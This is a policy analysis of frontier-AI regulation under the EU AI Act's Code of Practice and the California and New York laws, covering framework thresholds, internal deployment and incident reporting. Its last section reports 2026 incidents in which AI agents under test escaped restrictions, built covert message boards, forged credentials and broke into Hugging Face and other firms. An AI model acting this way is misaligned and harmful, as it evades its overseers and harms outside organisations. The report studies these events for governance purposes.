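A model that meets these conditions needs no independent outside evaluation before release. The company also does not have to give outside evaluators access after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still justify the comparison to the AI Office.

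If the company missed a risk in the reference model, it can easily miss the same risk in the new one, and these exemptions remove the outside review that might have caught it. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime unless the company or the AI Office finds a reason to act.

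A reference model that predates the Code may never have been assessed under it, though the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. In practice, the company can then rely on whatever testing it did under its own policies. This is an inference, since the text mentions only the date. The route will matter less over time, because few new frontier models will score as low as a model from early 2025.

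### The safety framework as shared evidence

The safety framework that companies pledged in Seoul later became a commitment in the Code and a duty in the three state laws. California's legislature justified the duty by finding that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

All these regimes let the developer write the thresholds, as the Code does with its risk tiers. Under the California and New York laws, a large developer describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as flexible, with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices".

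Later duties in California depend on those thresholds because the transparency report and the penalty for non-compliance both refer back to the developer's framework. Suppose a company's cyber threshold covers finding unknown software flaws but leaves out tricking employees into revealing their passwords. The company can test for flaws, report the results and comply with its framework without ever mentioning passwords in its state filings. The statutes set out each of these links, and it is fairly safe to infer that an omission will pass through all of them.

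The Code offers more protection because signatories must assess four compulsory risks, look for others, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A company that used OpenAI's 2025 framework would have to add harmful manipulation to satisfy the Code. The states' definition of catastrophic risk does not list manipulation, so the company could leave it out of its state framework. The AI Office is therefore more likely to catch a missing category than a threshold that the company has set too high within a category.

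The same material already circulates between regimes. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety practices align with the Code. METR (2025) has put a safety framework template in the public domain, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its idea of a perfect framework, so if many companies copied it, they could also copy its omissions.

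### What the Oxford comparisons found

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, helps show how far company practice matches the Code. The researchers searched public documents from over a dozen companies for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

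This suggests that the Code's drafters were mostly working with ideas that companies had already written about, but it is weak evidence of what companies do. Five companies are fewer than half of the sample, and a passage about a topic may promise much less than the measure requires. The final Code also has a different set of commitments from the draft. Stelling and colleagues did not present their results as a finding on legal compliance.

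*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. The standards set out a process for finding risks, while the frameworks tend to start with a list of risks the company has already chosen. Companies rarely gave a reason for a threshold's level or linked it to the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, by comparison, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

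The frameworks were also unclear about how companies combine results from different tests. Some companies use results from similar models to decide what to test, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether these companies systematically check how differences between the models affect risk. The standard for medical devices requires such a check. The frameworks did better than the general standards in other respects, such as setting early warning signs that trigger deeper testing and providing for outside stress tests.

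Companies may do more internally than they publish, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the comparison. Still, a regulator reading the published documents can check whether a company reports that its model is below a threshold but, without the missing explanations, can't easily judge whether the threshold is set at the right level.

### How much a shared document matters

To see why this dependence matters, suppose four checks each miss a certain risk 30 percent of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, all four miss it about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴).

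Now suppose all four checks rest on one document that omits the risk 20 percent of the time, in which case they all miss it. When the document includes the risk, each check independently misses it 30 percent of the time. The joint miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Chance that every check misses the risk |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.8% |
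| Four checks that rest on one document | 20.6% |
| Five checks that rest on one document | 20.2% |
| Four checks on one document that omits the risk 10% of the time | 10.7% |
| Three checks on the original document and one independent check | 6.6% |

A fifth check on the same document barely helps. Replacing one of the four with an independent check cuts the chance that all four miss a risk by about two-thirds, even though the new check is no more accurate than the others are when the document includes the risk. Nobody has measured the real rates, and real regimes fall somewhere between full dependence and full independence. An outside evaluator depends partly on a company's framework if they test only the risks it lists, and less if they choose other tests.

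There are still good reasons to share documents. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that a company can use a harmonised approach to comply with both states' laws if it allows for differences such as New York's shorter reporting deadlines. Sharing also gives staff more time for testing because they don't have to rewrite the same facts for several offices. The Code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

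Common documents also make companies easier to compare, which is part of why California's legislature wanted "standardized" reporting. So far, the state laws have standardised the topics much more than the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies define thresholds for the same risk differently, and that it is unclear whether one company's tiers represent comparable levels of risk. A regulator can still compare the frameworks to see whether one company has left out a risk that another includes.

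A shared document may also improve because more people read and criticize it. If their criticism reduced the omission rate in the example from 20 to 2 percent, the joint miss rate would fall to about 2.8 percent. The case for shared documents is therefore much stronger when outsiders can see and challenge their reasoning.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some company frameworks also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

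The reasoning involves marginal risk, the risk a model adds to an existing baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that OpenAI explicitly uses this idea and Microsoft appears to. OpenAI and Meta also limit their frameworks to "net new" risks. When a rival releases a dangerous model, the baseline rises, so the next model adds less risk even though the world has become more dangerous.

Supporters of such a clause can argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. But each company's release could become a reason for the next company to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process, though OpenAI's minimum still falls if the rival keeps lowering its safeguards.

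The state laws probably would not prevent such an adjustment, because a developer that uses an adjustment clause in its own framework is still complying with that framework. This is an inference, as the statutes do not mention rival releases.

The Code contains a narrower exemption that covers only security. Signatories do not have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model with openly available weights, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model than the one anyone can download. But the clause gives no method for comparing the two when the signatory's model is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field. The exemption also applies whether or not anyone has found the open model's risks acceptable.

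### Matters left to another regime

The California and New York laws leave much of the risk reduction to developers. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Anthropic, however, does not commit to unilaterally adopting the strictest safeguards it recommends. Nobody in either state therefore appears to have a clear duty to adopt them, though this is an inference from the legislatures' and Anthropic's stated positions. The Code narrows this gap in the EU by requiring developers to keep risk acceptable, though each developer writes the criteria for acceptability.

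The Code in turn leaves AI systems largely to other rules. Its recitals state that the safety chapter concerns providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems", and that other EU laws complement it. The Act's own rules for AI systems leave gaps, because the high-risk rules cover only certain uses and many of those rules have not yet taken effect.

Whistleblower protection has grown in the EU and shrunk in New York. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that existing legal protection was limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Commission has since opened one. New York's amendments removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower section. The amended act preserves rights under existing law, so employees there presumably have to rely on more general protections.

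California's legislature acknowledged more directly that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that additional legislation might then be necessary. It did not suggest that another regime already fills this gap.

Commentators can also cite a protection that is later removed. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 was too weak to serve as a federal standard and that New York's RAISE Act was a better model. The RAISE bill then required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. By the end of March 2026, amendments had removed that bar and the act's annual audit.

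## Which rules reach a model used only inside the company that built it?

Nearly all the firm duties in these regimes begin when a developer releases a model, but developers use models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Charlotte Stix and eight co-authors published in April 2025, as the first report of its kind on the risks and governance of internal deployment. Internal deployment includes models that customers will get within weeks and models they will never get, and the law may treat the two differently.

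### How in-house use differs from public use

A company that sells access to a model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and limits what customers can connect it to. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that staff often work without some of these protections because the company knows who its employees are and can accept the extra risk in return for better performance. Researchers at frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

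In-house systems can also have wider permissions. Some may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees can sometimes rewrite a system's standing instructions, and could make it harmful through malice or carelessness. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot may therefore pose quite different risks when its developer uses it internally.

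Some of this work goes into building the next generation of models. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that power AlphaEvolve. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives this example. Both that paper and the Stix report, which Pistillo co-wrote, single out automated AI research as a particular concern. If AI systems design and train their successors, capabilities could grow too quickly for people to understand, audit or control the result. Kwon and Casper add that the models a company uses internally shape the ones it later sells, so the public has a stake in the internal models even if every released model is safe.

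Most evidence about the scale of in-house use comes from the companies. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic wrote that it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. According to Pistillo, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. None of these figures measures how much work the models did without a person checking it.

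In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The statement is partly a forecast and does not establish that any existing model can replace a research team. But it concerns what AI does inside the company, which customers have little chance to observe. Under Anthropic's own policy, extra logging and outside review are now due. The state laws impose no consequence for crossing such a threshold beyond holding a large developer to its published framework.

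### Does the EU AI Act cover in-house use?

The AI Act has no clear rule on whether it applies to models deployed only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. The article appeared in September, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

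The case for coverage is simplest for AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put a system "into service" in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available. On that reading, a developer would put a system into service by giving it to staff in a European office. Article 2(1)(c) could extend the Act to companies outside the EU whose systems produce output that people use inside it. The Act might therefore apply if a company's European staff used research results produced by its in-house system in California.

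But covering systems would achieve little by itself, because the duties to evaluate a model, reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents apply to providers of general-purpose models.

For systems, Article 2(1)(a) covers both "placing on the market" and "putting into service", but for models it mentions only "placing on the market". Opponents of coverage can argue that the legislators left out "putting into service" deliberately, so a model that never leaves the company has not reached any market. Article 3(63) supports this argument because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, a model that is used only for AI research and never goes on sale is not a general-purpose model, however capable it is.

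Supporters of coverage can answer that "placing on the market" can include a company's internal use of its own model. Article 3(10) refers to supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", free or paid. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. Pistillo sets out this argument but doubts it, because it would erase most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

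Pistillo finds an argument from the EU AI Act's preamble more persuasive. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Staff can do little with bare weights, and a model that automates research needs tools, code and computing power, so nearly every model in serious internal use is part of a system. If giving that system to staff puts it into service, the duties for models apply too.

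Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, but they cite Pistillo's earlier work for it and thank Pistillo in their acknowledgements, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combined the two sentences and limited the exception to models without systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts using a model in essential internal processes as a form of placing it on the market. A model that writes the training code for its developer's next product is arguably essential to that product,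 so even one without systemic risk might not qualify for the exception.

This argument's weak point is that a recital can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo cites EU case law for both principles, though the second appears in a discussion of a different recital. The dispute therefore depends on whether Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or adds something the articles leave out. The sentence about systemic-risk models does not settle this, because a model must be a general-purpose model before it can be a systemic-risk one, and Article 3(63) may exclude it from the general-purpose category.

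Article 3(63) does not settle the dispute either, since its exclusion ends once a model is on the market. If in-house service counts as market placement, a research model loses the exclusion on the day staff begin to rely on it; otherwise, the exclusion could last for as long as the model exists. Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts or answers customers' emails would then fall outside the exclusion.

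### The research exemptions

Even if the Act can apply to a model used only in-house, its developer might rely on one of two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and brought it into use. Pistillo stresses the words "specifically" and "sole", since a company that uses one general model across its legal, personnel and engineering departments can hardly claim to meet either condition. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once a system is in service.

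Since the Act defines neither kind of research, Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place at full production scale. Pistillo applies the same tests of scale and purpose to AI. These tests would exempt a model that researchers train to behave badly in a laboratory setting so that they can study the behaviour, but not a system designed to use the chips that train commercial models more efficiently.

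The comparison has limits, some of which Pistillo points out. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. The EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and a developer could cite it to argue that automated AI research is scientific. The developer would still have to show that it built the model specifically for that purpose. It might try to avoid that requirement by building a research-only system around a general model and claiming the exemption for the system. Pistillo leaves this possibility open.

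Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work people do on a model, such as training and testing, but not work the model does for them. On that reading, the exemption would end when internal deployment begins. That moment may be hard to identify in practice, because a team can try a coding agent on a few tasks, give it more access each week and depend on it by the end of the quarter without anyone deciding to deploy it.

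### How much of the EU dispute matters in practice

The European Commission's broad definition of a model narrows the dispute. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. An unrestricted in-house version of a released model would be part of a model already on the market, and the provider would have to assess that model's systemic risks throughout its life. This follows from the definition, though a developer could contest it for a version with very different capabilities.

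The difficult case is a model from a new training run that the developer has not released in any form, often the most capable model the company has. Pistillo reports that the Commission's guidelines list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, which suggests that the Commission would consider some of these models to be covered by the Act also. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

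Location may matter as much as these definitions. Most relevant clauses require use or supply "in the Union" or on its market, and Pistillo notes that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. A company could keep a new model away from its European staff until release. The case for coverage is therefore strongest for a model that employees in Europe use in everyday business, and weakest for one that a developer uses only for research and only outside Europe.

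### What the state laws require

California and New York avoided much of this argument by writing internal use into their laws. Both states require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. When it reports a critical safety incident, it must note whether the incident involved internal use.

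The framework must also provide for a review of the developer's assessments when the developer decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that the test could be how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. These tests can conflict. If three engineers let a new model manage most of the next training run, the use is extensive by reliance but not by headcount. It is probably also more dangerous than 500 employees using the model to tidy up their emails, which is extensive by headcount. A developer could adopt whichever test suits it and defend the choice as reasonable.

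Kwon and Casper treat this undefined word as the threshold for all regulation of internal use, but the clauses they quote do not support so broad a reading. The word qualifies only the review, while the framework's section on internal risk and the confidential summaries apply to any amount of internal use. A developer therefore cannot skip the summaries by calling its use limited, but it can keep them short, because they cover only the assessments it has made.

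The public learns much less than the state does. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays in-house, because neither law counts internal use as deployment. Outsiders can read the company's general account of how it manages internal risk, but they may not know that a particular model exists.

California also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. The whistleblower protections apply to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who uses the model every day and notices something alarming. New York's law has no such channel. It applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it may not cover an in-house model that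 runs entirely in other states.

### Company frameworks, the Seoul pledge and government testing

The main company frameworks address in-house use mostly through thresholds for automated AI research. Google DeepMind has one for a model that accelerates research and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement is similar. These thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but the danger of in-house use also depends on what the company lets the model access. A model well below either threshold could still do serious damage if it had permission to change production code. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closer to covering this danger because its criteria include how heavily people rely on a system and whether it has access to sensitive assets.

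| Regime | What in-house use requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The duties for systemic-risk models, if the Act applies | The law is in dispute |
| California and New York laws | A section in the framework and confidential summaries | No public report on the model |
| Anthropic's framework | An analysis within 30 days and coverage in Risk Reports | Only for models that Anthropic finds significantly riskier |
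| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Security controls at High capability, and probably safeguards against misalignment for large-scale cyber use | Only security controls for High self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Review of the safety argument before large-scale use | Only at critical levels for AI research |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment before deployment | Signatories decide whether in-house use is deployment |
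| Government testing | Nothing automatic | Developers choose which models to share |

The Seoul pledge to assess risks before deployment covers internal deployment on a generous reading, but a company could take "deployment" to mean release. The British and American institutes can test an internal model if its developer offers access. The US framework of June 2026 concerns access before release, so a model with no planned release may never reach the point when the government expects access.

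### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper argue that the regulation of internal deployment has three weaknesses. The law is unclear about which in-house uses it covers, it relies on assessments at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information to know what companies are doing. They examined the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The legal texts support all three criticisms, though not equally in each jurisdiction.

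Unclear scope is mainly a European problem. The EU dispute is over whether any model duties apply, while the uncertainty in California and New York affects only one review. The scope of the company frameworks is often clear, but it depends on the company's own finding about its model. Kwon and Casper also warn that a developer subject to the Code could describe its offices as a low-risk setting and adopt weaker safeguards there. This is possible because signatories define their own risk tiers.

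The criticism of fixed assessments applies more widely. Customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, so released models have fairly stable versions. Inside the company, staff can retrain a model on private code every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants that develop separately. Kwon and Casper warn that small changes like these can add up between assessments. The developer could include a new assessment in its next summary to the state, but neither law requires one for each summary.

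The Code handles this better on paper, since its lighter tests can follow changes in computing power, tools or access throughout a model's life. But its fixed six-month update applies to a signatory's most capable models on the market. If an in-house model does not count as on the market, it misses the only check that does not depend on the developer noticing a change.

Regulators' lack of information is the hardest weakness to dismiss. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives the state a way to verify them. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and even then regulators may know nothing about the months of ordinary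 use that led up to it.

Kwon and Casper argue that most in-house models count as placed on the EU market under Recital 97. They also write that regulators will not receive detailed Model Reports on purely internal models, because the Code requires those reports only when a signatory places a model on the market. These claims are in tension, because if the first is right, a signatory should owe a Model Report once it builds the model into a working internal system. If no report is due, the AI Office receives mainly the company's general framework and any incident reports. The Commission could remove this uncertainty by stating whether market placement means the same thing in Recital 97 and the Code.

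### Knowing that a model exists

A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers a company's activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper point out that this order doesn't work for in-house models. To show that the law applies, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

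The Senate bill would let the US Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any covered developer, whether or not the developer had released anything, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would not cover in-house use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model in-house for years while breaking its duty to take part in the evaluation programme, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

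New York's law solves part of the problem by requiring a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The state will therefore have a list of developers, but not of the models they use internally. California has no such register. This hardly matters for the best-known companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because state officials already know about them. It matters more for a company that trains a large model quietly and sells nothing, and for any new model inside a well-known company.

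The European Commission may learn of a model months before anyone uses it, even inside the company that built it. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training computation before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold for systemic risk, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The notification must include the estimate to two significant figures and the method behind it, but it does not have to describe any planned internal use. According to Stan, the Commission can now also evaluate models before their release, so it can follow up on a notification.

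A developer that disputes that the rules cover in-house models could still decline to notify the Commission, arguing that a model intended only for research is not a general-purpose model. That position is hard to maintain because the developer would have to take it before training, when it often cannot know whether it will want to sell the model. If it later released the model, the Commission could ask why it had not notified earlier, and failure to notify can lead to a fine.

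Reports on released models can also point to internal ones. A signatory that sets out its development plans in a Model Report must mention any other AI it intends to use for that work. The report must also describe how the company has used the reported model in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. From a report on a public product, the AI Office could learn that the developer is using an unreleased model to build the product's successor, and could then ask about that model by name. But the description only has to be high-level, so the developer can mention this use without identifying the model.

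## Who had to be told when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations?

Outsiders learned about one of OpenAI's in-house models in July 2026 because its agents had broken into another company. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it take a long series of actions with little or no supervision. Anthropic and Google had disclosed similar incidents by September. All three companies had been testing how well their models could hack, which raised the question of whether a developer has to report it when a model under test affects outsiders.

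### From the first warning to disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent that should have been working alone during a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in July did not know that agents had used the service as a message board, or understand what that meant.

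On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked some of the agents' access, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

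Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure what the model could do. The hacking test was very hard, and some agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July one of them got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they later took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents built on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

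Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, eight weeks after agents first reached the internet, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement.

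OpenAI's full technical report concludes that the company's product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had not applied the same protection to its internal test, which probably delayed the discovery and everything that depended on it, including any report to a regulator.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for six days and published their findings on 26 August. METR (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at roughly 1,200. OpenAI had supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators noted that the earlier data was incomplete. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so the public relies mainly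 on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and the company's response after 13 July.

### Anthropic, Google and two quieter cases

The Anthropic incident was public by the end of July. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that one of the company's models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. A Google incident became public on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies, using credentials it treated as within the scope of the test.

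Two other OpenAI cases became public only because outsiders found them. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

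A week later, independent security researchers described what OpenAI's agents had done in May on RubyGems, an online software registry, and alleged that they had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems with the EU's AI Office. OpenAI had not reported the wiki case either.

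### Definitions and deadlines

The EU Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and the state laws require them to report "critical safety incidents". The two terms have different definitions.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
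| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | Normally 72 hours |

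The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer with weak monitoring gets more time because it finds out later. The Code also does not specify whose knowledge counts when one team has seen a problem but the managers responsible have not, as happened at OpenAI in May.

### Why the state laws may not have required a report

California's law was the only one of the three in force in July 2026, but all three define a critical safety incident in the same way. An event must fit at least one of four categories:

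- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

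A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in may fit none of the categories. The first three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the third category covers loss of control only if someone is hurt.

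An incident must meet every element of the fourth category to fall within it. Arnold and Llerena find it debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

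OpenAI's August account strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive but does not settle it. It describes agents that forged administrator credentials and communicated through channels the company had not approved. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. However, an agent can knowingly break a rule without trying to hide it, and these agents wrote their doubts in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

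The exclusion for tests is easier to deal with, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software in a controlled environment, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business. The first signs in May appeared during training, so the exclusion would not cover them.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities add some potential for harm. This break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

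However, there is a reasonable case that the July break-in was reportable under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists conduct that could lead to catastrophic harm, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the break-in involved both. The fourth category also requires only that an incident demonstrate increased risk, even if no such harm has occurred yet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

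California officials disagreed, saying the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Gemini case looks weaker still under the fourth category, because a model that mistakenly treats its actions as within the test is not deceiving anyone.

A developer may also need a full investigation to find out whether an agent deceived it or whether the risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this information before a report is due, since incident reports are supposed to produce it. A mandatory report would also have given California little information, because the law requires not much more than the date and a short description.

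### Was the break-in a serious incident under EU law?

There is a stronger case that the EU had to be told. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

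Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Many of these terms are vague or undefined.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and there is no sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, so the private data is a stronger basis for a report. If it included information about identifiable people, taking it may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The compromised servers and stolen credentials could also count as serious harm to property. Both arguments are plausible but not certain to succeed.

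The answer is much clearer under the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with a five-day deadline. OpenAI has signed the Code and linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, well within the deadline. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident.

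A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it must report only the Act's four outcomes. If it won that argument, it might not have to report an identical break-in. This is an inference from the two texts, and the AI Office could well dispute it.

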